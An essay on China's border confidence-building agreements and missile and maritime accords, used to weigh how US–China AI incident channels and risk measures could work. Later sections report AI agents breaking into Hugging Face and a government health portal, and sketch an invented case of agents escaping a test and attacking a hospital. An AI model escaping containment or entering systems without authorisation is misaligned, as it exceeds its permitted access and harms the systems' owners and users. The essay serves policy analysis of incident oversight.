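Fravel argues that a government can usually maintain a territorial claim at little risk, while war is dangerous and concessions are unpopular. But the claim spoils relations with the neighbour. This does more harm when rebellion breaks out near the border or the government's own survival is in doubt, because the neighbour can shelter the rebels or help to suppress them. Leaders then have reason to give up land in return for help. Fravel finds this pattern after the Tibetan revolt of 1959, the famine that followed the Great Leap Forward, the Tiananmen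 protests of 1989 and the unrest in Xinjiang in the 1990s.

The Central Asian settlements are strong evidence that bargaining power did not decide how much disputed land China received. China took about 22 per cent from Kazakhstan, 32 per cent from Kyrgyzstan, and 1,000 of the 28,000 square kilometres it had claimed in the Pamirs. It had received 52 per cent on the eastern Soviet border, from a much stronger state. In a leaked 1996 document, the Communist Party told officials to use diplomacy to make neighbouring states restrain separatists. Kazakhstan returned suspected separatists to China and closed newspapers, and Kyrgyzstan's president promised that nobody would use his country's soil against China.

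Fravel also considers and rejects the idea that China settled its borders to win friends against the United States. Chinese military spending and training did not keep pace with the growth in American power after 1991, and many of the settlements came before Washington took much interest in Central Asia.

His theory is about land and explains limits on armies less well. Limiting tanks does not help police catch separatists, and China could have secured Central Asian help through the boundary treaties alone, without opening its barracks to outsiders. The dates also pose some difficulty, because Chinese and Soviet leaders agreed to cut their border forces in mid-May 1989, before the army fired on the Beijing demonstrators in June. China's isolation after the killings may explain why it persisted with the talks, but not why it agreed to them.

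The Chinese government's fear for its survival after Tiananmen does not easily explain why it accepted ceilings in the north but not with India, since the same government dealt with both frontiers. Fravel's partial answer is that the 1993 and 1996 accords gave China most of what it wanted from India, a calm border and trade, so Beijing had less reason to make further concessions. In the north it also needed its neighbours' active help in Xinjiang.

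Shivshankar Menon, who steered the 1993 accord for India, thought the same insecurity left Chinese leaders unable to give up land, which is nearly the opposite of Fravel's conclusion. Fravel's view fits Central Asia better than it fits the Indian border, where no settlement followed, as Menon's view would suggest. Fravel does cite a newspaper report that China offered again in 1996 to give up its eastern claims if India gave up its western ones. Both men agree that insecurity made Beijing want quiet borders, so it probably determined whether China signed agreements, but neither account shows that it led to force ceilings or inspections.

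In 2005 Fravel expected insecurity to have less effect in future, because the Chinese state was growing stronger in its frontier regions and so had less need to compromise in its last two land disputes, with India and Bhutan. The dispute with India is still open twenty-one years later. *Things Fall Apart* (Fravel 2015) argues that China's assertion of its maritime claims was undoing the good relations it had built with its neighbours.

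China may also have wanted a quiet northern border so that it could concentrate on Taiwan, but the evidence for this motive is much thinner than for Xinjiang. The Shanghai agreement came soon after the Taiwan Strait crisis of 1995–96, but the troop talks had opened more than six years before the agreement. Concern about Taiwan also did not keep China from sending large forces to Ladakh in 2020.

### Cheap promises or real restraint

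Analysts also disagree about how much China values confidence-building for its own sake. Alberque and colleagues think China values it little. They write that China prefers "vague and voluntary measures" with the United States, and they cite a 2025 Pentagon report's conclusion that Beijing uses military contacts to reward or punish Washington. They criticise the researcher Frank O'Donnell for assuming that China wants risk reduction in general. Part of their evidence is an earlier chapter by David Santoro, who also co-wrote the study, and the Pentagon is not a neutral source, but the cancelled meetings they list are documented.

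The Chinese government gives a different reason for its caution. Its 2025 white paper on arms control puts crisis prevention first and condemns states that call for lower nuclear risks while creating crises. Alberque and colleagues read this as a demand that other countries defer to Chinese claims of sovereignty. A milder reading is that Beijing wants the United States to stop the patrols that cause dangerous encounters before the two countries discuss how to make such encounters safer. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *How Should We Read China’s First White Paper on Arms Control* suggests that the white paper may show more openness to voluntary measures. The white paper does not commit China to restricting specific weapons, according to Table.Media's *Arms control* (2025).

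Russian writers differ over how much China gave up in the northern agreements. Vitaly Vorobyov stresses how sensitive military openness was, while Dmitri Trofimov stresses how little China had in the zone. The two points are compatible, since admitting foreign officers can trouble an army even when it has little to show them.

Indian writers disagree mostly about who is to blame. The Delhi Policy Group holds China responsible, while Vijay Gokhale also faults India for giving force reductions too low a priority. If he is right, the lack of force ceilings is partly India's choice, and is weaker evidence that China was unwilling to accept them than it appears.

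### The missile-launch agreement with Russia

China and Russia signed an agreement in Beijing on 13 October 2009 to notify each other of missile and space launches. The agreement is not tied to a border zone, so it helps to show which conditions apply beyond the frontier. Russia wanted the notifications because China fires most of its long-range test missiles north or north-east, towards Russian territory. In April 2008 Vladimir Putin told President George W. Bush that his foreign minister was working hard to secure the agreement.

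According to Alberque and colleagues, the agreement covers ballistic missiles with a range of more than 2,000 kilometres, but only when China fires them in the arc from west through north to north-east, or Russia fires them in the arc from north-east through east to south. It covers space rockets launched in any direction. A side must give notice at least 24 hours and at most 30 days before a launch, stating the type of vehicle, the launch area, the date, the time and, for a missile, the expected area of impact. It must then confirm the launch within 48 hours.

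If China plans to fire such a missile westward on 20 March, it must notify Russia between 18 February and 19 March and report the launch by 22 March. However, the agreement lets each side withhold notice of one missile launch during the first five years and two a year after that. The parties keep all notices confidential and meet at least once a year.

China's State Council (2020) reported that the defence ministers extended the agreement for ten years on 15 December 2020, one day before it was due to expire. The extension formally entered into force only on 1 December 2021, according to Xinhua's *Extention of China-Russia missile launch notification agreement safeguards global strategic stability* (2021). The State Council had described it as effective from signing, so the two sides presumably kept sending launch notices in between.

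Both governments say that the agreement works. In a statement published by the Russian magazine *New Defence Order. Strategy*, the Russian defence ministry called it effective and linked its extension to American missile defences and American plans for new missiles in Asia. Outsiders cannot check whether the agreement works, because the notices are secret. The link to American missiles shows that the extension was also a political signal to Washington.

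The agreement suggests that good relations, equal duties and secrecy matter to whether China accepts limits. It applies to missiles built to carry nuclear warheads, which suggests that China will accept some obligations covering its strategic forces. Parity was not necessary, since Russia's nuclear arsenal was far larger than China's. But the agreement only requires each side to give notice. It does not limit missiles or allow inspections, and each side can keep its most sensitive tests secret.

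China has made no similar agreement with India or the United States. Alberque and colleagues say there is none with India because neither country tests missiles towards the other. They suggest several reasons for the lack of one with the United States, including a fear that notice would help American intelligence watch the tests. China did notify the United States, Australia, France, Japan and New Zealand before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific on 25 September 2024, but no agreement required it to do so or requires it to do so again.

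### The agreements with the United States

The US–China Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 19 January 1998 requires the two defence ministries to meet annually to discuss safety at sea, with working groups in support and special meetings when needed. Both sides must approve the agenda, and the discussions are confidential. The agreement does not forbid any manoeuvre or require notice of any activity.

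Washington had wanted a stronger agreement, modeled on its 1972 agreement with the Soviet Union on incidents at sea, which bans specified dangerous conduct by ships and aircraft. China objected that such a treaty would imply that it and the United States were enemies. Yet in July 1994 China had accepted comparable rules with Russia. Their agreement on dangerous military activities deals with accidental border crossings, radio jamming and unsanctioned missile launches, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia, China Sign Accident Agreement*. It also lets each side declare temporary danger areas at sea that the other must avoid. China therefore did not object to such rules in themselves, and it may have seen no insult in accepting them from a former enemy with which it had made peace.

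Xi Jinping proposed new measures in 2013, and after ten rounds of talks the two defence ministries signed two non-binding memoranda in the autumn of 2014. The memorandum on major military activities requires no specific notifications and only provides a framework for voluntary exchanges of information. The other sets rules of behaviour for encounters at sea, and the two sides added rules for air encounters in September 2015. These rules describe conduct to avoid and provide signals and emergency channels, much like the 1972 agreement that China had refused to copy. But according to Alberque and colleagues, China will not apply them in parts of the South China Sea where it claims sovereignty, which are among the places where they would be most useful.

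The US-China maritime meetings have followed the state of political relations. China turned down one of two proposed meetings in 2019 and stopped answering requests for briefings on the rules of behaviour. Meetings stopped in August 2022, after US House Speaker Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan. They resumed in April 2024 and have taken place twice a year since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree on agenda for maritime working groups in 2027*, which relays a South China Morning Post report.

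Officers now use the meetings to go through real cases. Reuters' *US, China held maritime security talks in Hawaii, Chinese navy says* reports that in November 2025 they discussed "typical cases" of encounters between their ships and aircraft. At the latest session, held in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November 2026, the two sides reviewed a year of the encounter rules and agreed on topics for 2027, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). Xi met President Donald Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November.

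Contact can fall even when Beijing is not punishing anyone. Saunders and King (2026), in *From Pandemic to Purges*, count 86 meetings between senior Chinese officers and foreign counterparts in 2024 and 53 in 2025. They attribute the drop mainly to purges, which left few officers senior enough to hold such meetings. The maritime working group still met twice in 2025.

China's agreements with the United States weaken the case that formal equality and secrecy explain when Beijing accepts limits. The rules are the same for both countries, and the maritime talks are confidential, but China has accepted no binding limit. The practical effect of equal rules on each side may explain more. On the northern border, they restrained mainly Russia, whose forces stood close to the line. Near China's coast, they would mostly make operations safer for American crews, since American ships and aircraft operate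 there far more often than Chinese ones operate near the United States. Global Times' *Chinese, US militaries hold candid, constructive exchanges on air and maritime safety* (2026) reports that China's navy complained about "close-in reconnaissance" when it announced the May 2026 talks. Beijing apparently fears that safer encounters would lead the United States to take more risks.

The same reasoning fits India. A ceiling adjusted for roads and terrain would have removed China's advantage in reinforcing quickly, whereas China gave up very little by accepting equal ceilings in the north.

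### How much the cases can prove

Practical burden is an easy explanation to apply in hindsight, because anyone who knows that China signed can find reasons why the terms were easy to meet. A proper test would require estimating the burden of a proposed measure before Beijing answered.

Only the Moscow agreement contains ceilings on standing forces and compulsory inspection, so every claim about what leads China to accept them rests on one treaty. Its Russian and Central Asian parts are not independent cases, because Russia and the three Central Asian states negotiated together. China might have refused Tajikistan the same terms if Russia had not taken part.

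Most of the proposed conditions were present on the northern border in 1997: relations were good, Russia was weakening, Xinjiang was restless, and the zone was narrow. That case therefore cannot show whether China would still have signed if one of them had been missing. The Indian border lacked several of these conditions, so the failure there cannot show which one mattered most. Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan are especially useful cases because one condition, the agreed boundary, can be examined there separately from the rest.

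Signed agreements are better documented than refused proposals. Some refusals are public, such as China's rejection of the Hague code and of a hotline that India wanted between the two armies' operations chiefs, but many others must have been made in private. A study of signed texts alone will make Beijing look more willing to accept limits than it is, and will miss conditions that failed to persuade it. A missing agreement can make Beijing look less willing than it is, because the other government may have been the one that refused.

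The records of the northern talks are mainly Soviet, and few date from after 1991. They show what Soviet officials thought China wanted in 1990 and 1991, before the five states wrote the final terms. No Chinese instructions to the negotiators of 1996 and 1997 are public. Such instructions could show whether the army would have accepted inspectors in a zone deeper than 100 kilometres. Until they appear, the link between the narrow zone and China's consent to inspection is a reasonable inference from its bargaining position and from what the inspectors were able to see.

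## What the border record suggests about AI risk measures

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold talks on AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. They set a date for the next round of talks but have not published rules on which incidents to report or how quickly. The agreement is therefore closer to the 1990 guiding principles, which left the details to later talks, than to the Shanghai and Moscow agreements.

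### The US–China arrangements in December 2026

At a meeting near San Francisco in November 2023, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping discussed the dangers of AI and authorised talks, which opened in Geneva in May 2024. Four people who attended the talks told the Los Angeles Times, for *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese delegates treated American worries about runaway AI as academic and soon turned to US export controls, which Beijing sees as an attempt to hold China back. Jake Sullivan, then Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that China naturally regards American proposals to limit any capability as a trap.

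In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed in Peru that humans must decide on any use of nuclear weapons. A government could keep this promise and still use AI to analyse warning data for the person who decides, so the promise is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as keeping AI out of nuclear command and control.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks, according to Sullivan. That changed in the spring of 2026, after the American developer Anthropic introduced Mythos, a model unusually good at breaking into computer systems. The two governments held a first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade consultations, China's commerce ministry said in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At the end of Xi's visit to Washington that month, they announced the continuing dialogue and the incident channel.

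*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from the website ChinaTechNews, quotes both official texts. The table shows them alongside the two sides' later accounts of the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen.

| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
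| Channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |
| Shenzhen meeting, 19 November | Humans must take part in major military decisions | AI must stay under human control |

The White House said the two presidents had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text does not use it. Neither text defines an incident, which is a more serious gap. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asks whether "incident" covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who will answer at each end.

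The US and Chinese accounts of Shenzhen differ more in substance. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, told CNBC that both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI but no specific limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's Czech article *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* ("An algorithm must not decide on life and death"). Without a joint text, the Chinese version is the safer guide to what Beijing has accepted.

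It is unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The Chinese site ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reported Bessent as saying that the United States would consult China on AI during the Shenzhen summit. The presidents did discuss AI there, and both governments could count that as the exchange. But the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* ("US–China AI dialogue begins") gave 27 November as the date of a separate round under the trade consultations. There appears to be no public report that the delegations met that day.

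The US and Chinese militaries have their own talks. Defence officials met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communications, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The militaries are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, but progress has been slow and views inside the US administration are divided. In early December Trump and Xi were about to meet for the fourth time that year.

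Public discussion of the AI channel usually compares it to a Cold War hotline. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, said the dialogue could serve as a confidence-building measure, which is closer to the language of the border agreements. No official or analyst appears to have used China's border agreements as a model for AI, so the comparison that follows is an inference from the agreements.

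### What each measure would need

The border rules worked on land because the parties knew what to count and where the rules applied. Some AI measures could meet both conditions, but others could not.

| Border measure | Counted on land | Agreed boundary on land | What AI offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query with a deadline | Days until the answer | The border area | The same count; any incident affecting computers in the asking country |
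| Notice of hazardous events | Nothing; a risk of harm is enough | The border | Systems entered or disrupted, and the country they are in |
| Notice of planned activities | Troops and tanks | 100-kilometre zone | Computing power or number of AI agents; no agreed boundary |
| Secret data exchange | Troops and weapons, unit by unit | 100-kilometre zone | Data centres and chips; national territory is an incomplete boundary |
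| Ceilings | Troops and weapons | 100-kilometre zone | Chips, although what they can do keeps changing |
| On-site inspection | Troops and weapons at listed sites | 100-kilometre zone | Chips at listed data centres; models are much harder to check |

A query procedure would be the easiest to transfer. The asking government would not have to prove where an intrusion came from, only that it had reached a computer on its territory. The answering government would need an office staffed around the clock and the legal power to get facts from companies. Paul Triolo, a consultant on China and technology policy, told VOA that both governments would first need domestic systems requiring the main AI companies to report serious incidents.

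Countries that agree to notify each other of hazardous events must decide which events are serious enough to report. Under the Shanghai agreement, which sets no numerical threshold, each side is to give timely notice when a military activity may harm the other. For AI, Triolo suggests requiring a report when an autonomous agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gains unauthorised access to systems in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the focus to be on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Triolo's threshold would give earlier warning but produce many more notices, some about break-ins that did no damage.

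Such break-ins have already happened. VOA reports that nearly 700 agents built with models from the American developer OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise, and that another OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes such accidents from deliberate attacks using AI. A duty to notify would work mainly for accidents, since a government behind an attack would be very unlikely to announce it.

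Among planned activities, training a very large model might be the nearest counterpart to a large military exercise. Developers know roughly how much computing power they will use, so the governments could set a threshold. But the figure is commercially sensitive, and companies can rent chips in a third country. The US Commerce Department restricted such remote access for Chinese companies on 16 November, so the US government does not treat territory as an adequate boundary.

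Notice of risky tests might be more useful. If a developer tests thousands of agents on hacking tasks, and some could reach the internet, an accident could look like an attack. With a day's warning, the minimum in China's missile-launch agreement with Russia, the other government would know whom to call. In the current talks, Bessent expects the two sides to exchange good practice on testing models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Gilad Abiri (2026), in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* ("US–China AI dialogue: what should come next?"), proposes discussing what developers must do before they release a system. Both ideas concern how developers behave, and neither would by itself require one government to notify the other.

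A secret data exchange could list data centres and the number of chips in each, much as the Moscow agreement lists army units and their tanks. Large data centres are fixed buildings that use a great deal of electricity, so the other side could compare the list with satellite pictures. Models are much harder to list, because a developer can copy or alter one without moving anything visible.

Keeping the figures secret made data exchange easier on the border because China was mainly hiding them from outsiders. In an AI exchange, China would have reason to hide its figures from the United States itself. A truthful Chinese list would show Washington how many American chips China had obtained despite export controls, while US authorities were investigating suspected smuggling of those chips. Beijing would probably refuse such an exchange even with a strict ban on publication.

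A ceiling can require more of one country than of the other. Suppose, with invented figures, that each country may run one million advanced chips, and that the United States has two million and China half a million. The United States would have to switch off half its chips, while China could double its number. The Moscow ceilings similarly required cuts from Russia and left China room to grow. China might accept such terms for AI, but the United States would have little reason to, because it wants to keep its lead. A limit on the number of chips would also weaken every year as chips and programs improved. Chan told the news agency AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

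Inspectors could count chips in a data centre as they count tanks in a shed, but the count would not show what the chips were computing. The Moscow protocol exempts rooms too narrow for a tank, but a similar exemption would not work for AI because a person can carry a device that stores a model. To check the model, inspectors would need access to software that companies and governments guard closely.

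China also accepted inspectors in a border strip that contained few of its important forces. Its leading data centres are among its most valuable assets, so the border inspections it has received since 1999 are weak evidence that it would open them to inspectors.

### An AI-incident query from first request to visit

The following example applies the steps of Article 9 of the Shanghai agreement to an invented incident. On 1 March 2027 a hospital in Chengdu loses access to its patient records. Chinese engineers trace the intrusion to rented servers in the United States but cannot tell whether a company, a criminal or the US government is behind it.

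- **1 March.** Beijing sends an emergency query. It gives the time of the intrusion and the addresses of the servers, and asks who is running the software and whether it is still active.
- **2 March.** The American contact office orders the server company to identify its customer, an AI developer. The developer finds that its agents have escaped from a test.
- **3 March.** The two-day deadline for emergencies expires. Washington answers that the government was not involved and that the developer has stopped the agents, but that it is still looking for copies elsewhere.
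- **5 March.** Beijing asks again about the copies. Article 9 sets no deadline for a second answer. An AI version should have one, because a surviving copy could do more damage while the governments correspond.
- **9 March.** Specialists from both sides meet by video. The Americans show extracts from the record of what the agents did.
- **16 March.** Washington invites three Chinese specialists to examine the full record at a government office. It decides what they may see and copy. Beijing cannot demand a visit to the developer's data centre, and neither side may publish what it learns.

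This would help with a problem raised by the researcher Christopher LaRoche in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, as The Straits Times reports. If AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure in either country, it is unclear how the other government could show it was not attacking. A fast answer is some evidence of good faith. Chinese engineers could also check whether the intrusion stopped when Washington said it did.

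The answering government could still lie. It could carry out the attack itself and blame a developer, and Beijing would have no right to search for proof. But there would at least be a specific false statement on record, which the government would have to keep consistent with whatever Beijing later discovered.

A more likely difficulty is that the government would not know the answer in time. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) describes an attack of 11 to 13 July that the company did not link to its own agents until 20 July. If a foreign government had sent an emergency query on 13 July, the reply would have been due five days before OpenAI made that link. An AI procedure should therefore allow a provisional answer that states what the government knows, what it is still checking and when it will write again.

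### Objections and replies

The United States and China share no land border, so they have no natural equivalent of the 100-kilometre zone. This is a serious objection to copying the Moscow agreement, because the zone's narrowness probably helped win China's consent. The lack of a border matters less for queries and notices, since China's missile-launch agreement with Russia works without a border zone.

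The two governments could also limit an AI agreement by subject, as the border agreements were limited to a narrow strip of land. They could begin with accidents that affect hospitals, power supplies or other civilian services, and leave out military systems and model design. Beijing might accept this because, like the border zone, it would not cover what Beijing most wants to protect. As with the border zone, the disadvantage is that some of the most dangerous systems would remain outside the agreement.

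Border armies report to their defence ministries, but a private company may hide an accident from its own government to avoid lawsuits or lost customers. This is a reason to pass domestic rules first, as Triolo suggests, because governments can require reports by law and punish concealment. An agreement is still possible, since a state could promise to investigate and answer without accepting blame for everything its companies do.

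AI also changes much faster than armies do. The five states took more than seven years to negotiate their ceilings and over four more to put them fully into effect. An AI agreement based on particular chips or models would go out of date in that time. Rules based on harm would last longer, because a hospital shutdown is serious whatever software causes it. The parties could also revise the technical terms regularly, but this would not make a ceiling workable if they had to renegotiate the numbers for each new chip.

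Civilian and military uses are harder to separate in AI than on the border, where the agreements dealt with soldiers and weapons. The same model can write software for a bank and look for weaknesses in an enemy's network. This makes Bessent's rule on military decisions harder to apply. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that the governments still have to decide which operations count as major and how much human involvement is enough.

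An incident procedure can avoid some of this if it is based on the damage done, regardless of the software's purpose. Reports would still need to reach the right officials. Finance and trade officials run the AI dialogue, while defence officials discuss military crises. If a company's agents entered a naval computer network, the affected country might treat it as a military attack before an explanation sent through the AI dialogue reached its defence officials. Sisson told VOA that incidents involving nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. The two governments would need to agree in advance on who passes such messages on.

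The objection about rivalry is harder to answer. Moscow and Beijing repaired relations in 1989 while the Soviet Union was withdrawing troops. The United States and China are still competing for the lead in AI, and McGuire says China is close enough to believe it can catch up. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, says Washington seeks strategic stability but insists on a favourable balance of power in the region, according to The Korea Times. At sea, China accepted only voluntary rules with the United States and stopped the meetings when relations worsened, which also supports the objection. The AI talks take place under the trade consultations, so a dispute over tariffs or chips could interrupt them too.

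Rivals can share an interest in avoiding accidents. India and China kept their military and diplomatic channels open after their soldiers killed one another in 2020. China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the American chip rules of 16 November, but three days later Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). This is only modest evidence that the AI talks can survive a quarrel over technology, because Xi's proposal did not require China to disclose or limit anything.

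Washington may also be unwilling to agree. In May 2026 Aalok Mehta, director of the Wadhwani AI Center, a Washington research centre, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI. The September agreement shows that support has grown at least a little since then. Trump's own position is unclear. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) appeared on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, but Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* cites a Fox News report that Trump said both leaders wanted regulations. The border agreements offer evidence about Beijing's terms but none about Washington's. If the two countries never agree on data exchange or limits for AI, either side could be the one that refuses, as India did when it rejected equal ceilings.
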